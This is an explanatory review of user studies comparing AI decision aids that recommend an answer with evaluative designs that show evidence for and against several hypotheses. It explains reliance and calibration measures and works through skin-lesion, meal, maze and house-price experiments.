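# User studies comparing AI that presents evidence with AI that recommends

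## The two designs and the measures used to compare them

An AI decision aid is software that uses a machine-learning model to help a person choose among possible answers to a question, such as which disease a patient has, whether a claim is true, or which price range a house falls into. The person makes the final choice. Most decision aids use a recommending design, which shows the model's top answer, with or without an explanation. An evaluative design shows evidence for and against the possible answers, or hypotheses, and recommends none of them. Miller (2023) proposed this design in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calling it "evaluative AI", and hoped that users would rely on evidence instead of recommendations.

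Several experiments have since compared the two designs. A common summary is that evidence without a recommendation keeps people from following a wrong AI but takes them more time and effort. Whether this is true depends a good deal on what "following" means when the AI's answer isn't shown.

### One skin lesion, three displays

Suppose a dermatoscopic image, a magnified photograph of a patch of skin, can show only a melanoma, an ordinary mole or a benign keratosis (a harmless growth). A model has found a whitish veil, irregular pigmentation and some regular dots in it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a real web application for this kind of task, described in *Visual Evaluative AI*. It covers seven diagnoses, and one version works with twelve named skin features.

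For each feature and each diagnosis, the application computes a weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of how common the feature is when the diagnosis is true to how common it is when the diagnosis is false.

weight of evidence = log [ P(feature | diagnosis true) / P(feature | diagnosis false) ]

A positive weight supports the diagnosis and a negative one counts against it. If a whitish veil appeared in 40% of melanomas and 10% of other lesions, the ratio would be 4 and the weight, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, would be about +1.4. The other weights in this table are also invented.

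| Feature found in the image | Melanoma | Mole | Benign keratosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitish veil | +1.4 | −1.7 | −0.4 |
| Irregular pigmentation | +0.7 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Regular dots | −0.7 | +1.1 | −0.7 |

The model's answer here is melanoma, so a recommending design shows the word "melanoma" and, if it includes an explanation, the melanoma column. That column includes the regular dots, which count against melanoma. The tutorial for the recommending version of the skin-cancer tool, *Understanding the Web Interface of Recommendation-Driven Decision-Aid*, likewise describes one panel of evidence for the recommendation and another of evidence against it. A recommending design can therefore show counter-evidence, but it leaves out the other two columns, so the user doesn't see that the regular dots are a fairly strong sign of a mole.

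An explanation-only design shows the melanoma column without its heading. The user learns that the veil counts for a diagnosis and the dots count against it, but has to work out which diagnosis. A dermatologist could probably infer melanoma, but someone who has never heard of a whitish veil has little to base a guess on.

In an evaluative design, the user can look at all three columns, and none is marked as the favourite. The matching tutorial, *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, has the user pick a diagnosis from a list of seven. Blue bars then show the features that support it and red bars those that count against it, alongside the relevant areas of the image and five training images with a similar feature. The user can examine as many diagnoses as they like, then sets seven sliders, one per diagnosis, that must add up to 100. The recommending version has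 the same bars, images and sliders and differs only in that the model picks the diagnosis to examine, so the comparison isolates the effect of who picks.

Both tutorials warn that the tool can find wrong evidence or give evidence the wrong weight. The study materials, under the title *Domain 2*, list seven features the tool uses as evidence, including lines made by hair.

Some evaluative designs differ from this one. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, gave one group all the evidence at once and made another group click a button to see it. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, included a hybrid design, in which one group got a recommendation and could then explore alternative interpretations.

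Users can also infer the model's answer from an evaluative display, even though the display doesn't state it. Anyone who compares the three columns above can see that melanoma has the most support, so a user who simply goes by the bars will choose the model's answer.

### Counting errors of reliance

Overreliance and underreliance are both rates, and they have different denominators:

overreliance = (cases where the AI is wrong and the user gives the AI's answer) / (cases where the AI is wrong)

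underreliance = (cases where the AI is right and the user gives a different answer) / (cases where the AI is right)

Suppose the AI is right on 7 of 10 cases, and the user agrees with it on 6 of those 7 and on 2 of the 3 it gets wrong. Underreliance is then 1/7, or 14%, and overreliance is 2/3, or 67%. Because overreliance is measured on only three cases, it can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100% for this user. To measure it more finely, experimenters have to include more cases that the AI gets wrong, but participants then work with a less accurate AI than they would use in practice.

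That choice matters more than it looks. When there are only two possible answers, the two rates and the AI's accuracy *a* together determine how accurate the user is:

user's accuracy = *a* × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − overreliance)

For the user above, this gives 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, the same accuracy as the AI alone. If a new design cuts overreliance by 20 percentage points but raises underreliance by 10, its effect on accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the user gains 6 percentage points of accuracy from cases where the AI is wrong and loses 7 from cases where it is right, a net loss of 1 point. With an AI that is right half the time, the user gains 10 points and loses 5. Reducing overreliance therefore does not always improve decisions, and an experimenter can influence which design does better by choosing how often the AI is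 wrong.

### Confidence, time and effort

Simple accuracy treats a hesitant right answer and a certain one alike. Several of the experiments ask for probabilities instead and compute the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome. Kornowicz gives the formula for a yes-or-no question:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the probability the user gives to "yes" on case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the truth is yes and 0 if it is no. Lower scores are better. A user who gives "yes" a probability of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on that case if the truth is yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is no. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 on every case, so a user needs an average below 0.25 to do better than that.

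The Brier score punishes overconfidence heavily. On yes-or-no questions, a user who is right in 7 cases out of 10 scores 0.21 by always claiming 70% confidence, 0.22 by claiming 80%, and 0.30 by claiming certainty, which is worse than the 0.25 for claiming 50% every time. A design can therefore improve the score just by making people less sure of their wrong answers, without helping them get more right. The formula can be extended to three or more answers by either summing or averaging the squared gaps over all the options, so a Brier score from a three-way task cannot be compared directly with one from a yes-or-no task.

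Kornowicz measured decision time as the seconds from the start of a task to the moment the participant submitted an estimate, averaged over the tasks. Timing a whole session is less precise, because it includes reading the instructions and filling in questionnaires, which take time under any design. If participants take longer with one design, neither measure shows whether they spent the extra time weighing the evidence or looking for the right button.

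For workload most researchers use the NASA-TLX, short for Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version the participant also compares the six items in pairs, fifteen comparisons in all, and each item's weight is the number of times the participant picks it as the more important:

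workload = (sum of weight × rating over the six items) / 15

Many researchers skip the weights and take the plain average. Physical demand then makes up a sixth of the score, even though it hardly varies when the task is moving sliders on a screen. Kornowicz gave participants the questionnaire once, after the last task, and reports the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this single rating covers the whole experience, a design that is tiring only at first may have little effect on it.

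### Reliance on an answer nobody sees

With a recommending design, overreliance means the user followed a wrong answer from the AI. This definition assumes that the user can form their own prediction about each case and consults the AI's recommendation before deciding. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) state these assumptions in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and find it hard to conceive of reliance without them.

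An evaluative design violates the second assumption because it gives users no recommendation to consult. To compare the two designs anyway, researchers use the same formulas but count how often the user's answer matches the model's hidden prediction. They often call the result "overreliance" in both groups, although in the evaluative group it measures agreement with a prediction the participants never saw.

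Some of that agreement is coincidence. With three hypotheses, a user who picks at random will match the hidden prediction a third of the time, and so shows 33% "overreliance" on an AI that played no part in the decision. The problem is worse with two hypotheses, because when the AI is wrong, the user can only be wrong by choosing the same answer. Overreliance then equals the user's error rate on those cases.

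Measured overreliance is also higher because the cases that fool a model are often hard for people too. A harmless mole that looks like a melanoma may mislead the model and the user independently, yet the user's wrong answer still counts as overreliance.

The same problem affects recommending designs, though it is less visible. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) point out that measures based on agreement ignore what the user thought beforehand, and so cannot show whether the AI changed anyone's mind. The usual remedy is a two-step protocol in which the user answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Here are the ten imaginary cases from before, now with a recorded first answer and only two possible answers per case.

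| | AI right (7 cases) | AI wrong (3 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer already matches the AI's | 4 | 1 |
| User switches to the AI's answer | 2 | 1 |
| User keeps a different answer | 1 | 1 |

The final answers are the same as before, so overreliance is still 2/3. But in one of those two cases the user was already wrong before seeing any advice, so the AI's advice led the user to change a right answer to a wrong one only once.

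Campagner and colleagues describe two measures that use the user's first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often users switch to the right answer when they start out wrong and the AI is right, which is 2 out of 3 cases in the table. Relative self-reliance is how often users keep their answer when they start out right and the AI is wrong, which is 1 out of 2 cases. Higher is better for both. They also propose an influence index, which is the AI's agreement with the user's final answer minus its agreement with the user's first answer. When they applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians, agreement with the AI was as high as 81%, but the influence index never rose above 0.27, so much of the agreement would have been there without the AI.

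Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measure whether people rely on AI when they should. Ten take what they call the traditional view, which uses only the final answer and whether the AI was right. Another ten take the appropriateness view, which uses relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The remaining two take a dominance view, which sorts every combination of first answer, advice and final answer into helpful and harmful kinds of influence. Raees and Papangelis repeat earlier critics' objection that the traditional view cannot distinguish users who judged the advice well from users whose answers merely overlap with the AI's.

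Even within the review, "overreliance" has two meanings. The main text uses it for accepting wrong advice. The formula in the appendix counts only the cases where the AI led the user to change a right first answer to a wrong one, and divides by all the cases where the user and AI disagreed at first. For the user in the table, the first definition gives 2/3 and the second gives 1/5, from the same ten decisions. Comparing percentages across papers without checking the denominators will therefore lead to mistakes.

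Twenty of the 22 experiments used a protocol with two or more steps. The evaluative studies could partly do the same, by asking for an answer before and after showing the evidence and checking whether it moved towards the model's hidden prediction. But asking for an answer first changes the behaviour being studied. Someone who has just answered "mole" goes into the evidence with a hypothesis to defend or test, and someone who has to think before seeing a recommendation is no longer using the recommending design the way most people would.

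### The comparison group

A no-AI control group, which does the same task without AI help, avoids much of this problem without changing the other groups. The experimenter knows what the model would have predicted in each case, and so can count how often unaided people give the same answer. This rate is the level of agreement to expect from coincidence and shared error alone.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that overreliance is 70% with a recommending design and 50% with an evaluative one. If unaided people also match the AI's wrong answers 50% of the time, participants who saw the evidence may have simply answered as they would have on their own, rather than used it to catch the AI's mistakes. If the unaided rate is 30%, the evidence did pull people towards the AI's mistakes, though less strongly than a recommendation did. Without an unaided control, researchers can't tell these two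 cases apart. Underreliance needs the same check, since people who ignore the aid will also miss its correct answers at the unaided rate.

A no-AI control also shows whether either design helps at all, since an evaluative design can beat a recommending one and still leave people no better off than with no AI. Kornowicz included one, as did Benk and Miller. Guo and colleagues set a higher benchmark, the accuracy someone could reach by optimally combining the human's own predictions with the AI's recommendations. Benk and Miller also argue that measures of accuracy and reliance can both fail to show a shift in how much evidence people require before they say yes.

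Both experiments are between-subjects, meaning that each participant works under only one condition. This keeps participants from carrying lessons from one design to the other, but people differ a great deal in skill and patience, so the groups must be large to average out those differences. Kornowicz calculated that five groups would need 375 people in total to reliably detect a medium-sized effect. An experiment of that size could easily miss a small difference between two designs, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not rule one out.

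In a within-subjects experiment, every participant uses both designs and serves as their own comparison. This requires far fewer people, which is a great help when the participants are doctors. But the order of the designs matters, because a participant who learns from the evaluative version that a whitish veil points to melanoma still knows it when using the recommending version. Experimenters therefore vary the order and use new cases for the second design, and the two sets of cases have to be about equally hard.

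Ratings of preference and effort are also easier to interpret when the same person has tried both versions of the AI. The skin-cancer materials include four questions comparing the versions on a scale from −5 (the recommending version is best) to 5 (the evaluative version is best). Participants in a between-subjects experiment could not answer these questions because they use only one version. They could rate its workload as moderate, but only relative to whatever else they have in mind.

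## Up to 2023: why researchers proposed withholding the recommendation

Researchers proposed withholding the recommendation because explanations had worked less well than they hoped. Those in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people, had expected users to read the reasons behind a recommendation, notice when those reasons were bad, and overrule the AI. Experiments from 2020 onwards showed that users often failed to do this.

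### Explanations made wrong advice more convincing too

Earlier experiments had seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, but they used an AI that was more accurate than its users. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI 75%. Anything that gets people to defer to such an AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand the explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and ran new experiments in which people and the AI were about equally accurate.

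They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. Two involved judging whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. The AI got 84% of the reviews right. The third task was to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school entrance test, of which the AI got 65% right. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most supported the answer.

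On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. They scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was better than people or the AI did alone, and 88% when an explanation was added. No kind of explanation significantly improved scores over showing just the answer and confidence on any task.

That flat average combines two opposite effects. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong. With 42 reviews right and 8 wrong, a gain of 1 percentage point on the first group offsets a loss of about 5 on the second, though Bansal and colleagues do not make this calculation. On the book reviews, however, explaining the AI's answer improved performance on its mistakes by 5%. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and may have learned to discount the AI.

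Many participants also used the explanations to read faster, not just to check. Among those who mentioned using them, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said the highlighting helped in this way.

One version recommended an answer but highlighted words supporting both the positive and the negative answer. In a pilot on beer reviews, people followed wrong advice less with this version than when they saw only the case for the AI's answer, presumably because the counter-evidence made them consider the alternative. But they also did less well when the AI was right. Nearly three years before Miller's paper, Bansal and colleagues went on to suggest an essentially evaluative design, in which the AI summarises the best evidence for every option and makes no prediction. They warned that users might lose the speed they gain from a recommendation.

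### Making people think first

If people don't engage with explanations, software might be able to prompt them to. Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements, and psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions on people receiving AI advice.

Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with something lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour, with about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing the second-largest source instead.

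Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. The forcing versions made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. A no-AI control group had only the photograph. These are the results for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Explained recommendation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
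| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong answer (overreliance) | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did far worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they would have without the AI. For the full decision, which combined removal and replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

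Overall accuracy did not improve either, apparently because people who stopped following the AI's mistakes also stopped following some of its correct answers. If the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, the averages in the table imply that underreliance, the share of those questions people got wrong, was about 28% with an explained recommendation and 33% with a forcing design. This is a rough calculation that the paper does not make, and it uses averages the researchers had adjusted statistically.

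The evidence that forcing designs take more effort is weaker than later summaries suggest. Participants rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not find the task more difficult (2.84 against 2.86). They liked and trusted the forcing designs slightly less, but neither difference was significant. The trade-off that Buçinca and colleagues stress comes mostly from correlations showing that the more people liked or trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. The trade-off also depends on the user. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists measure as "need for cognition", forcing cut overreliance from 77% to 57%, but they liked it less. Among the rest, overreliance fell from 50% to 37%, but neither that fall nor any difference in liking was significant.

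### Showing the explanation alone

All of the forcing designs still end with a recommendation or offer one. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, removed the recommendation. They measured learning, on the theory that people who think about an explanation will remember its content. Participants saw pairs of meals and said which contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each nutritional fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up in three questions, one before the AI's help, one with it and one after.

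The scores below measure improvement over the first question, from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (no mistakes left). The baseline is the same people's improvement on facts for which they had no AI and learned only whether their answer was correct.

| | With the AI's help | Afterwards | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both (268 people) | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
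| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped in the moment, but people learned only from the explanation-only design, and a repeat with a new sample gave the same result. Having people answer first (the middle row) was one of Buçinca's forcing designs, and here it produced no learning. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it may reduce overreliance by making people stick to what they already think, without making them read the explanation any more closely. If so, one would expect higher underreliance.

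This is the best early evidence that withholding a recommendation changes how people think, but it has a large gap. The simulated AI was always right, so the experiments could not measure overreliance. The explanations were also very easy to use. Telling people that avocados are fatty nearly gives them the answer when one of two meals contains avocado, whereas pointing out a whitish veil doesn't do the same for a choice among seven diagnoses. The researchers tested explanation-only and recommendation-plus-explanation in separate experiments, so the difference between 0.34 and 0.42 in the first column may come from having different participants.

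### When checking is worth the trouble

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to ignore explanations by weighing the effort of checking the AI against what they gain by it. In most earlier experiments, checking the explanation had been about as much work as doing the task. For example, a user who has to read one paragraph to verify an answer about another has little reason to check.

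To vary that effort, five studies with 731 people used mazes with four exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. With four exits, someone guessing at random would match the AI's wrong answer only 25% of the time.

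Highlighting the path made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes. On large mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced overreliance and raised accuracy, because following a coloured line is much less work than solving the maze. The benefit disappeared when the researchers replaced the line with written directions ("left, up, right, up"). In a small follow-up, they turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong answer. People also relied less on wrong advice when they earned 50 cents for a correct maze than when they earned one cent.

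Participants in the last study could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

This result counts against blaming the recommendation for overreliance, since these users saw one every time and overreliance still fell, to zero in the extreme case. But a path through a maze is an unusually good explanation, because anyone who follows it to the end knows for certain whether the answer is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that ordinary explanations, such as highlighted patches of an image, are incomplete and may not work the same way. A doctor can see that a mole has regular dots and still not know whether it is a melanoma. Evaluative designs may therefore achieve little by withholding the answer if the evidence is hard to use, and showing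 evidence for seven hypotheses gives the user more to check than showing it for one.

### Explained advice in 2026

AI explanations are now far more fluent than highlighted words, but the problem remains. In August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, a study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, 623 lay people classified images as melanoma or mole, while 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students chose among four skin diseases, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four displays. The simplest showed only the AI's prediction and its confidence, and others added explanations such as a heat map or text from a large language model.

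Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the written explanations made lay people more likely to trust the AI whether or not it was right. Bansal had found the same effect with explanations that were less well written. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that vague rationales often convinced people more than specific ones. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did, and they did best when they saw the prediction without an explanation.

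That last result fits the complaint against explanations but not the remedy of keeping them and dropping the prediction, since the prediction seems to have been the part that helped clinicians. However, the study compared ways of explaining a prediction and didn't test showing evidence for several diagnoses side by side.

People also relied on the AI more when they saw its explanation before forming their own view, and the reports suggest asking users to commit to a hypothesis first. However, in a 2026 face-matching experiment, delaying the AI's advice reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. The rough calculation from Buçinca's meal study points to the same tradeoff.

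### Miller's alternative

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023), a position paper with no experiment of its own, goes further than proposing that people wait for the AI's recommendation. It begins with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then why. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives you evidence for and against it, and never offers an answer. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster.

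Miller starts from six criteria for what a decision aid should do, five of them adapted from research on decision-making in organisations. He then scores existing designs against these criteria, using judgement rather than measurement.

| A good decision aid helps people to ... | Explained recommendation | Cognitive forcing | Evaluative design |
|---|---|---|---|
| find options and narrow them down | no | partly | yes |
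| identify the possible outcomes of each option | partly | partly | yes |
| judge which outcomes are most likely | partly | partly | yes |
| see how each option affects the people concerned | no | no | no |
| weigh the options against each other | partly | partly | yes |
| understand how the aid works and when it fails | yes | yes | yes |

In most cases, "partly" means that the aid does this only for the option it recommends. None of the designs helps with the fourth criterion, so an evaluative aid might help a doctor judge whether a lesion is a melanoma, but not how much a scar would matter to the patient.

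Miller then describes how people reason, starting with what the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called "abductive reasoning", the process of explaining a surprising observation. A person notices something odd, comes up with hypotheses that would explain it, looks for evidence for and against each, and settles on the one that fits best, returning to the question if new evidence turns up. The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found something similar in experts, who use intuition to narrow the options to a few likely ones and then examine those one by one. Because experts' hypotheses come from intuition, Miller doesn't want software to suppress it in favour of slow, deliberate thought.

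An explained recommendation interrupts this process by changing what the user has to explain. The doctor wanted to know why a patch of skin looks the way it does, and now has to work out why the software classified it as melanoma. If the doctor disagrees, the software offers little else. Even a contrastive explanation, one that answers "why melanoma and not a mole?", only justifies the AI's choice. It doesn't present the strongest evidence for a mole, or compare a mole with a third possibility. Miller regards this as persuasion, and thinks it leads people to fixate on the recommended answer. Cognitive forcing doesn't fix that, because it only delays the recommendation.

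The evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than the paper implies. Miller cites both Buçinca's and Gajos and Mamykina's experiments as showing that explanations did not reduce overreliance, but the AI in the latter made no mistakes, so the experiment could not test whether people followed wrong advice. A study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph better supports showing evidence *against* a hypothesis. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then tried to prove it wrong did best.

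Miller's proposed interface follows from this reasoning and resembles the skin-lesion application that Le and colleagues later built. In Miller's sketch, the tool puts the three most likely of seven diagnoses in bold without ranking them. For one of these, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), it shows that the lesion's location on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support the diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. Miller identifies two main differences from cognitive forcing. Users control what they explore, and the tool supports their own process of testing hypotheses.

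Even here the AI steers the user somewhat. If it leaves the right diagnosis out of the three in bold, a busy doctor may never look at that diagnosis. The paper also allows other variants. One shows a probability for every option, which Miller admits could cause the same fixation as a recommendation. Another lets the user answer first, and the AI steps in if it strongly disagrees. Because a study of one interface tests only that interface, it is hard to say what result would count against "evaluative AI" as a whole.

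### What the proposal predicts

Miller doesn't set out formal hypotheses, but the paper makes several claims that an experiment could check:

- **Overreliance should fall**, because users have no recommendation to fixate on and see evidence against an option as well as for it.
- **Underreliance should fall too.** The argument here is that people will pay more attention to evidence about their own ideas, which they can explore as they like, than to a machine's opinion.
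- **Users should have to work harder than with a recommendation**, and will probably like the tool less. The effort may still be lower than with no aid at all, since the tool can narrow the options and put the important evidence first.
- **Decisions should be better**, in return for that extra work.

The second claim looks the weakest. Hiding the AI's answer removes the easiest way to benefit from it when it is right, and cognitive forcing seems to have increased underreliance just by delaying the answer. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations may ignore evidence too. The third claim seems to conflict with the poll, in which nearly everyone preferred Prudence, but people can evidently like the idea of an adviser who makes them think without wanting to use one for hours.

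Miller limits the proposal to medium- and high-stakes decisions for which a person is accountable, and which come up rarely enough to leave time for exploring the options. For low-stakes, urgent or very numerous decisions, a recommendation may be the better design. An online worker who judges dozens of cases for a few dollars is not the user Miller has in mind, so a poor result with such workers would not settle how well the design works for a doctor with a difficult case. But the experiments in which explained recommendations did so badly used the same kind of participant. Buçinca's participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of swapping ingredients. Anyone who discounts later results because of who took part would also have to discount much of the original case for withholding the recommendation.

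## Early 2024: the house-price experiment finds less overreliance

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) was, as far as its authors knew, the first controlled comparison of the two designs. The 302 participants, again online workers, judged whether houses belonged in a low, medium or high price range. Each was randomly assigned a recommending, an explanation-only or an evaluative design. People with the evaluative design went along with the AI's mistakes much less than people who saw a recommendation. But so did people with the explanation-only design, so the extra evidence may not explain the improvement.

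### Twelve houses and six wrong predictions

The houses came from a public dataset for Ames, Iowa. Le and colleagues sorted them into three price ranges, balanced the data so each range had 640 houses, and chose six features to show people: quality of construction, age, location, kitchen quality, fireplaces and central air conditioning. One house was 53 years old and scored 5 out of 10 for construction and 1 out of 4 for location. It had air conditioning, a poor kitchen and no fireplace, and its price was in the low range.

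All participants saw these six facts. The recommending group also saw the AI's prediction, "low", and a bar chart of how strongly each feature counted for or against it. The explanation-only group saw the same chart without the word "low". The evaluative group saw no prediction but could open a chart for each of the three ranges from a drop-down list. Participants then divided 100 points among the ranges by how likely they thought each was, and the range with the most points counted as their answer.

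Before starting, participants worked through three practice houses with model solutions. One was 58 years old, with average construction and two fireplaces, and all its bars were positive. In the evaluative version, the solution took one step, choosing "medium" because all the evidence for it was positive. In the explanation-only version, people first had to work out which price range the bars were about. According to the solution, it couldn't be high because the construction was only average, and it couldn't be low because the house's age would then have counted more strongly in favour and the fireplaces would have counted against. Few people are likely to do that twelve times for £4, even with a £2 bonus for getting nine houses right.

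The AI was right about six of the twelve test houses and wrong about the other six. In each group, it was confident about three houses and unsure about three. Le and colleagues measured confidence by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and rises as the model spreads its probability out. They counted a prediction as confident if its entropy was below 0.3 and unsure if it was above 0.7. If they used natural logarithms, the model gave each confident prediction a probability of more than 90%, and each unsure prediction was more uncertain than an even split between two price ranges.

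The AI was therefore confident and wrong on a quarter of the test houses. Participants knew it could be wrong but not how often. Anyone who copied it every time would have got six houses right and missed the bonus.

### What the bars meant

Each bar showed a feature's weight of evidence, the measure used in the skin-lesion example. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) had adapted this old statistical idea to explain machine-learning models. In the paper's example, a fever is twice as likely in a patient with flu as in one without, so its weight for flu is log 2, or about 0.69.

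A weight of 0.69 on a house feature would also double the odds of a price range. If the three ranges are equally common, the odds that a house is in the low one start at 1 to 2. A feature with that weight in favour of "low" makes the odds even, which raises the probability from 33% to 50%.

Weights from several features can be added up if the features are independent. Le and colleagues note that because all three price ranges were equally common, the range with the highest total is also the model's prediction. The evaluative group could therefore work out the hidden prediction by adding up the bars. The model behind the charts treated the features as independent, which they surely aren't. For instance, old houses often have old kitchens, so counting both against a high price partly counts the same thing twice.

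A weight also leaves out how common the hypothesis was to begin with. If only one patient in a hundred has flu, a fever with a weight of 0.69 raises the probability of flu from 1% to about 2%. When Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had ten machine-learning practitioners use a tool based on these weights, most could answer questions with it, but some struggled with prior probabilities. People didn't face this difficulty in the house-price task because the ranges were equally common. Since some diseases are rarer than others, a doctor who went by the bars alone would tend to overdiagnose the rare ones.

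Le and colleagues wanted people to adjust the AI's evidence using their own judgement of what matters, as a doctor should ignore dense hair in a picture of a mole. They told all three groups that construction, age and location mattered more than the other features because they are harder to fix. This advice is doubtful because the task was to say which price range a house belonged in, and a feature's weight already reflects how well it predicts that. A fireplace may be a good sign of an expensive house even if an owner could easily add one. The advice may have led some people to dismiss good evidence, but it can't by itself explain why the groups' results differed, since all three received it.

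### Fewer mistakes followed, more correct answers missed

These are the averages for each group:

| | Recommending (102 people) | Explanation-only (99) | Evaluative (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.2% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The recommending group followed the AI on an average of 4.4 of the six houses it got wrong, compared with 3.2 for the evaluative group. The recommending group gave a different answer from the AI on an average of 1.1 of the six houses it got right, compared with 1.5 for the evaluative group. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for overreliance and p = 0.001 for underreliance).

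Although the averages differed, the median participant in both groups followed four of the six wrong predictions. The groups differed mostly at the extremes. At least a quarter of the recommending group followed all six wrong predictions, while at least a quarter of the evaluative group followed no more than two. Everyone in the evaluative group followed at least one.

Miller's position paper implied that both overreliance and underreliance would fall. In this experiment, overreliance fell by 21 percentage points, but underreliance rose by 7. Le and colleagues, who include Miller, acknowledge a slight increase. How much that increase matters depends on how often the AI is right, and the AI in this experiment was right far less often than most useful systems are.

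### Hiding the answer and adding the alternatives

Unlike a recommending design, an evaluative design hides the AI's answer and adds evidence about the other options. The explanation-only group had the answer hidden but did not get the evidence about other options, so its results help separate the effects of the two changes.

Hiding the AI's answer cut overreliance by 20 points, nearly all of the reduction from the evaluative design, but it also raised underreliance by 23 points. Overreliance fell mostly because people followed the AI less often. They barely distinguished its good predictions from its bad ones, agreeing with it on 59% of the houses it got right and 54% of those it got wrong.

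Adding evidence for the other two ranges made no further difference to overreliance (p = 0.946), but it cut underreliance from 41% to 24%, reversing nearly three quarters of the increase caused by hiding the answer. The evaluative group agreed with 76% of the AI's correct predictions and 53% of its wrong ones, a gap of 22 points before rounding. The recommending group agreed with 82% and 74%, a gap of 8 points. Le and colleagues do not present their results this way, but this comparison is the experiment's best evidence for the evaluative design because it suggests that people became more selective about when to agree with the AI.

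In this experiment, hiding the AI's answer curbed overreliance without any extra evidence, so presenting evidence was not what reduced it. This undercuts half of the common summary. The evidence for competing answers mattered because it let people use the AI even though they could not see its answer.

The second step still does not isolate the effect of seeing the alternatives, because the evaluative group saw more charts and also knew which price range each chart was about. The labels alone may account for much of the improvement. The two effects are hard to test separately, because labelling the explanation-only chart turns it back into a recommendation. One possibility would be to let people open a single labelled chart that they choose.

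The explanation-only design did poorly, which also limits what one can conclude from Gajos and Mamykina's meal experiments. Le and colleagues point out that the explanations in those experiments were easier to connect to an answer.

### What people wrote about their choices

To find out how people used the charts, Le and colleagues ran the task again with 95 new participants and asked them to explain each answer in writing. They kept this separate from the main experiment because giving reasons makes people think harder, which could have changed the reliance figures. They discarded 109 poor responses and marked each of the remaining 1,031 as using the AI's evidence, the facts about the house, or both.

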